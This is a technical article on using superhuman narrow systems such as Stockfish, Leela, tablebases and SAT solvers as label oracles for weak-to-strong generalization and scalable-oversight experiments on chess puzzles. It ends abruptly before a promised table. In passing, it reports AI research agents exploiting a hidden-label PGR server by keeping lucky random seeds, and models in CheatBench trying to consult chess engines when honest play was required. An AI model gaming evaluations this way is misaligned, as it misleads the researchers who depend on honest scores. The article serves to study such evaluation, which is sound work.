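# Superhuman narrow systems as label oracles for testing generalization past human level

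## What a label oracle is and which tests need one

A label oracle is a system whose answers researchers hide from another method and treat as correct when scoring it. It is usually a narrow program that outperforms every human at one task. A chess or Go engine combines a position evaluator with search to pick moves. A SAT solver determines whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, and a physical simulator computes how a system such as an airflow or a molecule will behave. AI safety researchers use these programs to address a measurement problem that human experts can't solve.

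Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard technique for training language models. People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Researchers who study *scalable oversight* look for methods that keep working when raters can't. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

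Suppose someone reports that a method gives correct answers to questions no expert can settle. Experts can't check this claim, because their marks on those questions would be guesses. They can mark the questions they understand, but ordinary supervision already works on those. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) illustrates the problem with chess. A spectator can judge a superhuman program by whether it wins, but can't pick out its bad moves, because no human knows the right ones.

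A strong engine can pick out many of them. So a researcher can train a language model on chess with deliberately poor labels, keep the engine out of the training, and then score the model's moves using the engine's as an answer key. This puts the trainer in roughly the position people would be in with a system smarter than themselves, while still allowing the results to be checked.

### Supervisor, student and ceiling

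Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) supplied most of the vocabulary in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The OpenAI team wanted to know how a model would turn out if it understood more than its human trainers. They had no broadly superhuman model, so they had a small language model take the humans' place in training a more capable one.

The *weak supervisor* is a model or person whose labels train a more capable model, the *strong student*. The student might learn to copy its supervisor, errors included, but researchers hope that a large pretrained model already has most of the skill and needs the weak labels only to show it which task to do.

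To find out how much skill was there to begin with, the researcher trains a separate copy of the strong model on the oracle's labels. The score of that copy is the *strong ceiling*. *Performance gap recovered*, or PGR, places the student between its supervisor and the ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{ceiling score} - \text{weak score}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor finds the oracle's move in 40% of a set of chess positions, the student in 55% and the ceiling model in 70%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the oracle's labels, and a negative value means it does worse than its supervisor.

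PGR is a fraction of a gap, so it carries no information about the size of the gap. A student at 41%, between a supervisor at 40% and a ceiling at 42%, also gets 0.5. The choice of the lower reference point matters too. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point out that a strong model with no task training at all may already beat a trained weak one. They therefore measure progress from the strong model's untrained score, and call the result Supervision Gap Recovered. If the strong model in the chess example had scored 50% before any training, its student would have gained 5 of a possible 20 points, or 0.25 instead of 0.5. *Trust Functions* (2026), a weak-to-strong study that includes strategy games, also measures from the untrained model. (Hase and colleagues use "oracle" for a model trained on labelled hard data, which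 is close to what Burns and colleagues call the ceiling.)

*Ground truth* means the correct answer, although machine learning papers often use the term for whatever labels came with the dataset. An oracle's label can be wrong, like any other label. Since all the scores in the formula are computed from the same answer key, an error in the key can change every score.

### Keeping the labels out

Burns and colleagues concede that nobody will have ground truth for tasks that only superhuman models can solve, but they allow themselves ground-truth labels for scientific and evaluation purposes. It is easy to go beyond those uses. In one analysis, they tracked the student's true accuracy during training and stopped at its peak, before the student learned more of the supervisor's mistakes. On language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the model at the end of training. They rightly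 call this cheating, because a trainer without ground truth would not know when to stop. They also checked their methods against ground truth many times during development, so they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks to keep some results unaffected by those checks.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, went further in 2026, because their researchers were AI agents with every incentive to find the correct labels. The agents' task was to invent better ways of training a strong model from a weak one's labels. Wen and colleagues removed all labels from the agents' working environment and had them send predictions to a remote server, which returned only a PGR. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two humans who spent a week tuning earlier methods. But the score itself carries information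 about the labels, and the agents exploited it, for instance by trying random seeds and keeping the lucky ones. Limits on submissions suppressed such tricks only when they were as tight as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. One of the agents' better methods then gave no gain above the noise when Wen and colleagues tried it in Anthropic's production training. Hiding the labels is necessary, but a method tuned for a long time against an oracle's score has still partly learned from the oracle.

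### Grading difficulty

Besides scoring the student and setting the ceiling, the labels help sort items by difficulty. Burns and colleagues did this for language tasks with a procedure that requires an answer key. They trained models of increasing size on correct labels and recorded, for each unseen item, the smallest size at which that model and every larger one got the item right. For example, if only the second-smallest of four models gets an item wrong, the item's difficulty is the size of the third-smallest.

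Difficulty grades allow a different kind of test, one of *easy-to-hard generalization*, which is success on hard items after training with reliable labels on easy items only. The supervisor makes no errors but provides no labels above a certain difficulty. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), for example, divides a set of competition mathematics problems by their official level and supplies worked solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

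A model that succeeds on items people find hard may not have been tested on items that are hard for it. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of items in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models, then compared these estimates with human measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics dataset, and in several other datasets longer answers went with slightly easier items.

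### What has to be superhuman

Descriptions of these experiments tend to conflate three properties: the label source is better than any human, the items are too hard for any human, and the student ends up better than any human. An experiment can have the first without the other two.

A chess engine far stronger than the world champion can label a position with checkmate in one move, but a beginner can check that label by looking at the board, and a model that finds the mate may still lose to a club player. Real datasets contain many such items. The Lichess chess puzzles that Burns and colleagues used include one rated 695. Lichess rates puzzles by treating each attempt as a game between the puzzle and a person, with both sides gaining or losing points as chess players do, so a solver rated 2000 gets a puzzle rated 2000 right about half the time. Burns and colleagues' hard set contains puzzles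 rated above 2000, which are beyond most players but, given how the ratings work, within reach of strong ones.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, surpassed every human player without a stronger player to label its moves, because the rules of Go determine who wins. People can't reliably answer forecasting questions today, and no program has the answers either, so the labels have to come from the outcomes once they are known.

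Testing a claim that a method works past human level requires items that people can't judge and better-than-human labels for those items. Whether the student must also be superhuman depends on the claim. If a mediocre chess model improves on positions its supervisor misjudges, that is fair evidence about learning from a flawed supervisor. It is much weaker evidence about supervising a system stronger than any person, because such a system may fail in ways that weaker ones don't.

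### Sandwiching, the older design

Before researchers turned to oracles, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed *sandwiching*, a plan that uses people throughout. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without any help from the more capable group, who then check the result. For medical advice, laypeople would train or question the model and doctors would grade its advice.

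Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind. Participants without specialist knowledge chatted with an unreliable language model while answering either exam questions from many fields or questions about a story of some 5,000 words under a five-minute limit. For simplicity, the experimenters graded against existing answer keys rather than using live experts. With the model's help, people scored about 10 percentage points above the model alone and up to 36 points above their own unaided results. In each of the two groups of five, one participant outscored the model unaided (on the exam questions, this participant scored 84%, against 57% for the other four). Bowman and colleagues excluded both because the design requires the model's ability to fall between the participants' and the experts'.

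Sandwiching can't test a method beyond the level of the experts who grade it. Bowman and colleagues call the experts' evaluation an upper bound on the quality of the supervision signal. If the model is right where the expert is wrong, the model's answer counts as an error, so a method that lifted a model past its graders would look as if it had started to fail. Cotra anticipated this problem and asked in an appendix how anyone would verify a method once models beat all humans at a task. She guessed that techniques that had worked for people at several levels of ability would probably keep working a little above the highest level.

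That guess is an extrapolation, and a label oracle lets researchers test it. The oracle replaces the experts, and a weak model can replace the laypeople. Cotra had set Go aside as a case study because a win or a loss is an exact training signal, and she wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as health advice, that have no such signal. Oracles are available mainly for tasks like Go, so researchers who use one can test beyond human level but give up the fuzziness, and they have to proceed as if the exact signal were unavailable.

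Some tests need neither experts nor an oracle. Fluri and colleagues look for contradictions among a model's answers. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup can't consistently give it less than a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong but doesn't identify which one. A model free of contradictions may still be wrong throughout, so consistency checks can expose a bad method but can't measure accuracy or PGR.

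### Why anyone should believe the labels

An oracle is useful only if its labels are more trustworthy than the labels people would give, and the reasons to trust an oracle's labels differ considerably between oracles.

The most reliable labels come from an exact solution. A chess tablebase, for example, lists the result under perfect play for every position with few pieces. Its makers compute these results by working backwards from positions where the game is over, so a result can be wrong only if the program has a bug or the file is damaged. Nobody can compute such a table for the full game.

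Some oracles attach a certificate to the answer, which is evidence that a simple program can check without trusting whoever produced it. When a SAT solver finds that a formula is satisfiable, it can output values that satisfy it, and anyone can check them by plugging them in. A simple program can also check a formal proof. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) bases an evaluation scheme on such checkable "witnesses", for use when no human can follow an answer in full, and warns against applying it to ethics or policy, where there may be no witness to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks formal verifiers highest among eight kinds of checking and notes that almost no field besides theorem proving comes with a sound oracle.

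Simulators only approximate physics, because their equations leave things out and a computer solves them in finite steps. Their labels therefore have some error, which the user has to estimate. The survey ranks physical oracles and simulators third and human expert judgment sixth.

Game engines fit none of the survey's tiers neatly. Outside the positions a tablebase covers, their moves are unproven, and the evidence for them is their record of beating everyone. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) argues that engine evaluations can serve as an oracle once the search budget, the number of positions the engine examines before answering, is high enough. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) is more cautious. Because chess remains unsolved, it treats engine evaluations as a "robust heuristic" rather than ground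 truth. The more cautious view is better for scoring single moves, because a record of wins is evidence about an engine's choices on average. Even Leela Chess Zero, which is superhuman, occasionally gives very different evaluations to a position and its mirror image.

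## How game engines produce labels

A game engine labels a position in two stages. An evaluator estimates who is winning in a given position and by how much. A search then applies the evaluator to positions that could arise several moves later and works back from them to find the best move now. The label is that move, its score, or both.

For chess, the input is usually a line of text in a notation called FEN, which records where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and which special moves are still available. FEN leaves out the earlier moves, so an engine given only this line can't detect that a position has already occurred twice and that a third occurrence would be a draw.

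### Stockfish: a fast evaluator and a deep search

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine that beats any human even on old hardware. Its search builds on *minimax*, the assumption that each side will pick the move worst for the other. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can reach a position worth +0.5 or one worth +2 to White. After the second, Black can reach −1 or +5. Black will choose the lower number each time, so the first move is worth +0.5 and the second −1, and White should play the first. *Alpha-beta search* gets the same answer with less work. Once it has found the reply worth −1, it skips the other reply, because the second move is already known to be worse than the first.

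The engine searches one half-move ahead, then two, then three, and its *depth* is the number it has reached. Finding a checkmate in five moves takes depth 9, because the line contains five moves by one side and four replies. A position typically offers 20 to 40 moves, and according to the Stockfish project's FAQ, a search that examined all of them would stall at around depth 8 to 10. To get further, the program drops branches that look bad, searches doubtful ones less deeply, and follows forcing moves such as checks beyond the nominal depth. At high depths, version 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average, which works out to some 640 million positions at depth 50. As a result, it misses some short checkmates that plain minimax would have found early. A label "at depth 30" therefore does not mean that the engine has examined every possible sequence of 30 half-moves.

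Such a search needs a very fast evaluator. Stockfish uses a small neural network that runs on an ordinary processor and takes less than a microsecond per position. It is fast partly because a move changes only a few squares, so the program updates its previous calculation instead of starting again. On the fastest machines, Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second.

### Leela Chess Zero and KataGo: a large network and a selective search

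Leela Chess Zero follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine, has the same basic design. Each engine's network is much larger and usually runs on a graphics processor. It produces a *policy*, which is a probability for each legal move, and a *value*, which estimates the result of the game.

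*Monte Carlo tree search* uses the policy to decide where to look and the value to judge what it finds. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree of moves explored so far. In AlphaZero's version, it chooses at every position $s$ the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions reached through that move, $P$ is the probability the policy assigns to the move, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count the earlier visits to the position and to the move, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. A move with few visits gets a bonus that shrinks as its visits accumulate. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the average for each move on the path. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

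Monte Carlo tree search behaves differently from minimax because it averages the results of its visits. If a move has one strong reply among thirty harmless ones, minimax immediately gives the move the score of the strong reply. Monte Carlo tree search lowers the move's average only after it has visited that reply many times.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much search contributes by testing Leela and AlphaZero on 10,000 chess puzzles with and without it. Leela solved 88.6% using only its policy, 95.9% using only its value estimates for the position after each legal move, and 99.6% using the full engine with 400 simulations. AlphaZero's figures were 56.1%, 82.0% and 95.6%. A researcher who takes labels from the network without search saves computing time but gets a noticeably worse oracle.

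Agreement between Stockfish and Leela is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between independently built engines would be. The two engines search very differently, but their evaluators have become related. The Stockfish team trained the network of version 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had rescored.

### What the score means

Chess engines traditionally report scores in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 once meant an advantage comparable to one extra pawn. In Stockfish, it now means that the engine would win half its games from that position against an equally strong opponent at a particular speed of play, and draw most of the rest. At a score of 0, nearly all games would be draws. Stockfish can also print the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and Leela has a separate network output for them. The expected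 score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw, so 50% wins and 50% draws gives 0.75.

Centipawns from different engines are not comparable, according to seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, because a program can rescale its scores in any way that preserves the order of the moves. The unit also changes between versions of the same engine. For one development version of Stockfish, a developer refitted the win-draw-loss model to 3.1 million games, and the model's normalizing constant rose from 377 to 385 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, 2026).

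Ruoss and colleagues built ChessBench, a large set of positions with Stockfish labels, and converted centipawns into a win percentage with a formula from Lichess, a free chess website:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208 \times \text{centipawns}}}$$

At +100 centipawns, the exponent is −0.368, and $e^{-0.368}$ is about 0.692. Dividing 100 by 1.692 gives 59.1%. Stockfish's own scale gives +100 a different meaning because it describes engine play, while Lichess fitted its curve to games between people rated around 2300, who lose far more won positions than an engine does.

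The curve flattens at both ends, which is the main reason to use it. A mistake that takes a player from 0 to −300 centipawns lowers the win percentage from 50% to 24.9%. A mistake of the same size that takes a player from +900 to +600 lowers it only from 96.5% to 90.1%. The conversion preserves the order of finite scores, so it matters for experiments that measure how bad a move was, but not for those that only check whether a model found the best move.

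The other common measure is *centipawn loss*, the drop in the engine's score caused by a move. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* computes it with Stockfish 17.1 at depth 30, treating the engine's scores as a strong heuristic, not as truth. It sets negative losses to zero, caps the rest at 1,000, and assigns 1,000 to illegal moves. A move can have zero loss even if it isn't the engine's first choice. In one of the study's positions, Stockfish's first choice was a quiet bishop move. Leela captured a knight instead, which had zero loss by Stockfish's evaluation but would have been marked wrong under exact-match scoring.

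### How the search budget changes the label

Lichess publishes Stockfish evaluations of nearly 395 million positions, and the sample entry in Lichess' description of the data shows how unstable a label can be. Users' browsers had searched the same position three times, asking for one, two or three candidate lines:

| Lines requested | Positions searched | Depth | Best move | Score in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
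| 1 | 207 million | 36 | bishop to e4 | +3.11 |
| 2 | 93 million | 34 | bishop to e4 | +2.92 |
| 3 | 162 million | 31 | pawn to h6 | +1.90 |

The ChessBench formula converts the score in the first row to a 75.9% chance of winning and the score in the last row to 66.8%. The smallest and largest searches both rank the bishop move first, while the middle one ranks a pawn push first, just 0.04 pawns ahead of the bishop move. Requesting more than one line probably explains part of these differences. Stockfish's FAQ recommends requesting only one, because analyzing alternatives takes effort away from the best move.

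An engine's strength as an oracle also depends on how it divides its time among moves. For ChessBench, Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds for each legal move, or about 1.5 seconds for a typical position. They compared this with a normal 1.5-second search, in which the engine concentrates on the promising moves. In a tournament between programs, the normal search was rated 224 Elo points higher, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to score roughly three points out of four. For the same computing time, searching each move separately produces a weaker oracle, but it is still reasonable if the aim is to score all the moves and not just find the best one.

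A search budget also means little without the engine's version, because Stockfish 17 matches the analysis quality of version 14 in a sixth of the time or less. The effect of a time limit depends on the hardware, so a budget given as a number of positions searched is easier for others to reproduce. An experiment that labels positions "with Stockfish" and reports neither version nor budget has not fully specified how its labels were produced.

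### Tablebases: exact labels for small positions

When few pieces remain, a program can replace estimates with a complete calculation. It lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and marks the checkmates as lost for the side that has been mated. Then it works backwards:

1. If some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, the position is won.
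2. If every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, the position is lost.
3. The program repeats both steps until a full pass adds nothing new. All the positions still unmarked are draws.

A capture or promotion changes the set of pieces and so leads to another table, which the program has to finish first. The number of passes the program takes to solve a position also gives the distance to the end of the game. The result doesn't depend on an evaluator or on any assumption about which moves look promising.

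The tables grow very quickly as pieces are added. Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, generated the positions for several endings after removing mirror images. King and queen against king has about 21,000 won or drawn positions, while a 1% sample for king, rook and bishop against king and pawn contains 1.6 million. Complete tables go up to seven pieces, counting the kings, but a game starts with 32. Nobody has proved whether the starting position is a win or a draw, and for most positions in an ordinary game an engine's estimate is the best label available. Because the tables are exact, they are useful for testing engines. Sadmine and colleagues found that Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero both make errors in small endings, though much less once they search 400 positions.

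Stockfish can consult these tables during its search. Since version 16, it reports a score just below 200 pawns when it has found a forced route into a won tablebase position. A score of 199.50 means the route takes 50 half-moves. Because these scores encode a proven win and the length of the route, not an advantage in pawns, anyone who averages raw scores has to treat them separately.

### Lichess puzzles

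Most chess experiments with language models take their test items from Lichess, which offered about 6.06 million puzzles for download in July 2026. To make them, Lichess went through 600 million analysed games, picked out interesting positions, and had Stockfish analyse each one again, searching up to 40 million positions. This took more than 100 years of processor time. Each puzzle begins just before the opponent's last move, so a researcher has to play the first listed move before showing a model the board. The solution the model has to find starts with the second listed move.

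In *New Puzzles are here!*, Lichess promised a single clear solution for each puzzle. Every move the solver has to find must be an "only move", meaning that any alternative would leave the solver considerably worse off. The generator tests this by comparing win chances instead of centipawns. A position where the best move is worth +9 pawns and another is worth +6 doesn't qualify despite the three-pawn gap, because both moves win. The one exception is checkmate in one move, where Lichess accepts any move that gives mate.

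Lichess calculates puzzle difficulty ratings from people's attempts using Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is. New puzzles start with volatile ratings, and the ratings of established puzzles can drift. One Lichess user compared a sample of ratings over time and found that most had fallen, with larger drops for harder puzzles. A cutoff such as 2000 may therefore select different puzzles in different years. Stockfish plays no part in the rating, so a puzzle can be hard for people and trivial for the engine.

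*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, November 2026) filtered its test puzzles for this uncertainty. The study trained image and video generators to mark the best move on a picture of a board. It tested them on 10,000 puzzles from eight difficulty bands, each with at least 200 attempts and a low rating deviation. Stockfish 19 also scored every legal move at depth 12, with at most 4 million positions per puzzle. The engine's first choice matched the listed answer on 99.8% of the test positions, which leaves about 20 disagreements.

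That figure is good evidence that a modest search is enough for this kind of item. It is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because an earlier Stockfish with a larger budget had produced them. Lichess had also selected the positions for having one clearly superior move, and an engine should agree with itself most readily there. (Razlighi and colleagues describe only the first move of a puzzle as necessarily unique, but Lichess applies the rule to all of the solver's moves.)

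Razlighi and colleagues used different types of oracle for different games. For Connect Four, they used an exact solver and accepted any column that preserved the best possible result. For Go, they could compare the image model's moves only with KataGo's preferred move, and the two matched in 31.1% of positions.

### ChessBench

Ruoss and colleagues wanted labels for ordinary positions as well as tactical ones. They took 10 million games people played on Lichess in February 2023 and removed duplicate positions, leaving about 530 million. Stockfish 16 then evaluated each position and, separately, every legal move in it. With around 30 legal moves per position, this produced 15.3 billion move scores. At 50 milliseconds per move, the scoring would have taken a single processor 8,864 days, or about 24 years.

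The oracle's best move is the one with the highest win percentage, and the procedure picks arbitrarily among ties. Ties are common in won positions because Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves and ChessBench converts all such reports to 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in five get the same label. One model trained on these labels played a mate in five when a mate in three was available. Others sometimes switched between winning plans until the game ended in a draw. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this during play by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the model's top five moves all scored above 99%.

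The scores also have a subtler flaw. Stockfish caches the results of earlier searches, and Ruoss and colleagues did not clear the cache between scoring one move in a position and the next. Searches for moves later in the list could reuse those results, so the first moves got slightly less accurate scores. The error is small but systematic, because it depends on the order of the list and not on the position on the board.

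An engine that searches 2 million positions a second covers about 100,000 in 50 milliseconds, one four-hundredth of what Lichess spends on a puzzle candidate. Ruoss and colleagues tested whether more time would help by training small models on labels made with 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds per move. The models solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of a fixed set of puzzles, so ten times the search time brought no visible gain. This result justifies using short searches to label training data for a small model. It doesn't justify using them to grade a strong model, which would lose points for correct answers wherever it judged a position more accurately than the oracle.

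### Keeping a public oracle hidden

Lichess publishes the solutions with its puzzles, and ChessBench is also public, so a language model may have seen some of the answers in training. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids this with 100 positions that appear nowhere else. Its generator plays six random moves for each side, continues the game with Stockfish at a randomly chosen strength, and then uses the engine at full strength to find positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed. It discards those where the answer is an obvious capture. Of five human players who tried a sample, the best two agreed with the engine on 75% of the puzzles. Epoch AI later found that it could not verify which version of Stockfish had made the answer key.

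Using new positions doesn't stop a model from consulting the oracle during the test. Stockfish is publicly available, and an agent with internet access or a command line can download it. *Disentangling generalization and memorization* forbids outside tools in its prompt and counts their use as a failure, but the prohibition works only if the model obeys it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) left an engine accessible in board games that called for honest play, and the share of games in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Cutting off network access prevents an agent from downloading a ready-made engine, but an agent that can still run code could write a simple one.

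## Weak-to-strong experiments on chess puzzles

The first weak-to-strong study, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2023, included chess puzzles. Most of its tasks were yes-or-no questions about text, where guessing gets half the answers right. A chess puzzle has one correct move out of perhaps thirty, so a supervisor can be wrong in many ways and a student can't do well by guessing.

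### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, meaning models that have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Across the study, the largest model had taken about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The chess experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a small model on 50,000 Lichess puzzles with the correct answers. This model was the weak supervisor.
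2. The supervisor labeled another 50,000 puzzles. Its label was always the move to which it gave the highest probability, right or wrong.
3. A larger model, the student, trained on these weak labels. A separate copy trained on correct answers to set the strong ceiling.
4. All the models predicted the first move of 5,000 new puzzles, and an answer counted only if it matched the Lichess solution.

The models received each puzzle as the list of moves leading up to it, in standard chess notation, without a board. GPT-4's pretraining data contained many games in this notation, all by players rated 1800 or higher. The moves in those games weren't always the best ones, but a large student model still knew a good deal of chess before the experiment.

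PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, so the students barely outperformed them. It could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as student size increased, the opposite of the trend on the language tasks.

Part of that fall comes from how PGR is calculated. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and its students solve 30%, whatever their size. A student with a 45% ceiling has a PGR of 0.4, while a larger one with a 70% ceiling has a PGR of only 0.2, because the same 10-point gain is divided by a larger gap between supervisor and ceiling. In the actual experiment, the students' accuracy did flatten out as they grew, and may have dropped slightly for the largest.

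Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less often but did not find many more of the right moves. The lower agreement is evidence against the explanation that larger students improve little because they are better at copying their supervisor's mistakes.

More worryingly, some strong students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. The weak labels had harmed their performance, and a trainer without an oracle would have had no direct way of knowing. PGR doesn't reveal this loss, which is one more reason to measure from the model's skill before puzzle training, as Hase and colleagues do.

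### Bootstrapping

Since small gaps gave good results and large gaps gave poor ones, Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in several small steps. This is *bootstrapping*, an older idea in alignment research in which people would align a slightly superhuman model, use it to align a smarter one, and so on. In the chess version, the weak supervisor labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which labeled puzzles for a larger one still, which labeled puzzles for the final student. Each of the three rounds of training used 50,000 fresh puzzles.

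An invented example shows how intermediate supervisors can help. Four models would score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on correct answers. If the first supervises the fourth directly with a PGR of 0.05, the fourth scores 23%. If each model instead supervises the next, with PGRs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the second scores 28%, the third 37.6% and the fourth about 46%, for an overall PGR of 0.43. The PGRs in the example shrink because the second and third models fall short of their ceilings of 40% and 60%, which widens the gap at the next step.

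Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of flattening. No new ground-truth answers were added after the first supervisor's training, so the improvement had to come from the intermediate models' existing knowledge of chess. However, the full chain used three times as many puzzles as direct training. The gains were small on the language tasks and absent on reward modeling, as expected, since PGR didn't fall as the gap between supervisor and student grew in those settings.

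### Filtering the labels

Another approach is to throw out the bad labels. Burns and colleagues tried a simple version of this by training the student only on the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. They saw the same pattern in chess and in language tasks.

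*Trust Functions*, the 2026 study from Johns Hopkins University, uses a more elaborate filter. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, its internal state, before it produces each piece of output. Earlier research had found that this state often carries information about whether an answer is right, even when the model's stated confidence doesn't. A *trust function* is a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a weak label is to be correct, and the researchers trained a small neural network to compute it from the weak teacher's internal state. (They use "teacher" for what Burns and colleagues call the supervisor.)

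For chess, the method works as follows:

1. The weak teacher trains briefly on 10,000 puzzles with correct answers. Without this step, base models often fail to produce a valid move at all when they get a position as a list of pieces and squares.
2. The teacher answers a separate set of puzzles for which the researchers have the correct answers. They save its last-layer internal state at the end of each move and note whether the move was right.
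3. The small network learns to predict right or wrong from the saved state.
4. The teacher answers a large pool of new puzzles. The trust function scores each answer without seeing the solution, and the researchers keep the 50,000 with the highest scores.
5. The student trains once through the selected puzzles, using the teacher's moves as labels.

In tests with the smallest teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, a trust function trained on 50,000 puzzles ranked a correct move above an incorrect one 96% of the time. With 1,000 training puzzles, the figure was 84%. It fell to 74% when the function read the state just before the teacher produced its move instead of just after. The signal therefore seems to depend heavily on the particular move and not just on how hard the position looks.

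The teacher found the right first move in only 6.9% of test puzzles, but about 95% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. The largest student, Qwen3-14B, scored 38.1% after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 44.1% after training on filtered ones. Training on the same number of random puzzles with the dataset's own correct answers gave a score of 39.9%, lower than training on the filtered weak labels.

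The 6.9% figure probably overstates the contrast. If only 6.9% of the labels in a set are correct, assigning every label a probability of 6.9% gives an average squared error of 0.064. The trust function's average squared error on its validation puzzles was higher, at 0.113, even though its probabilities were accurate to within about two percentage points on average and it separated right from wrong labels well. This is possible only if the teacher got noticeably more than 6.9% of the validation puzzles right.

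### Why filtered labels beat correct ones

To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the puzzles, the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the dataset's answers. The 14B student then scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. Most of its advantage over the 39.9% student therefore came from which puzzles it trained on. (The small remaining difference is partly a matter of moves that the dataset marks wrong but an engine rates highly.)

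The trust function tends to select easier puzzles, because those are the ones a weak teacher gets right. To test whether this explains the results of filtering, the researchers drew random weak labels with the same spread of puzzle ratings as the filtered set. This raised the 1.7B student's score from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% from filtering. It lowered the 14B student's score from 38.1% to 35.9%, so easier puzzles alone don't explain the result for large students. Neither comparison gave a student correct answers to random puzzles of matched difficulty, so it remains unclear how much training on easy puzzles with correct labels would achieve.

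Filtering by the teacher's own confidence takes less compute than using the trust function and sometimes worked just as well. Keeping the moves to which the teacher gave the highest probability brought the 4B student to 36.9%, against 35.4% with the trust function. The same filter brought the 14B student to 37.5%, slightly worse than keeping moves at random.

### Chaining filtered students

The researchers then built a chain like the one in the OpenAI study, adding the filter at each step. Each trained student became the next teacher, from the 0.6B model up to the 14B one:

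| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, directly from 0.6B | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Filtered, directly from 0.6B | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |

The chain without a filter added only one point for the 14B student. This does not strongly contradict the results of Burns and colleagues, because direct training across the full gap had already worked nearly as well as training on the dataset's answers, which left the chain little to improve. The gap was also much narrower than in their experiments, since the 14B model has about 23 times as many parameters as the 0.6B one.

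The filtered chain did better, but it needed correct answers repeatedly. A trust function takes one teacher's internal state as input, so each new teacher needs a new function and labeled puzzles to train it. In the chess experiments, those puzzles came from the same source as the ones the student learned from. Someone with 50,000 labeled puzzles of the right kind could train the student on them directly. The method becomes useful for oversight if a trust function trained on problems with labels also works on problems without them, which the chess experiments didn't test.

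### Two measures of recovery

The results were much weaker for OLMo2, another family of language models. With OLMo2-1B as the teacher, the 13B student scored 41.5% when trained on filtered labels and 54.5% when trained on the dataset's answers. Filtering still beat random selection, which gave 38.3%.

*Trust Functions* reports how much of the possible improvement a student achieved with a score called *recovery*:

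$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{untrained student's score}}{\text{score after training on the dataset's answers} - \text{untrained student's score}}$$

The numerator and denominator start from the untrained student, while PGR starts from the weak teacher. In chess, the untrained score was 0% for every model, because base models did so badly at producing valid moves in the format of the test. A student therefore gets credit for learning to write moves as well as for learning to pick good ones. The last column of this table applies the PGR formula to the same accuracies:

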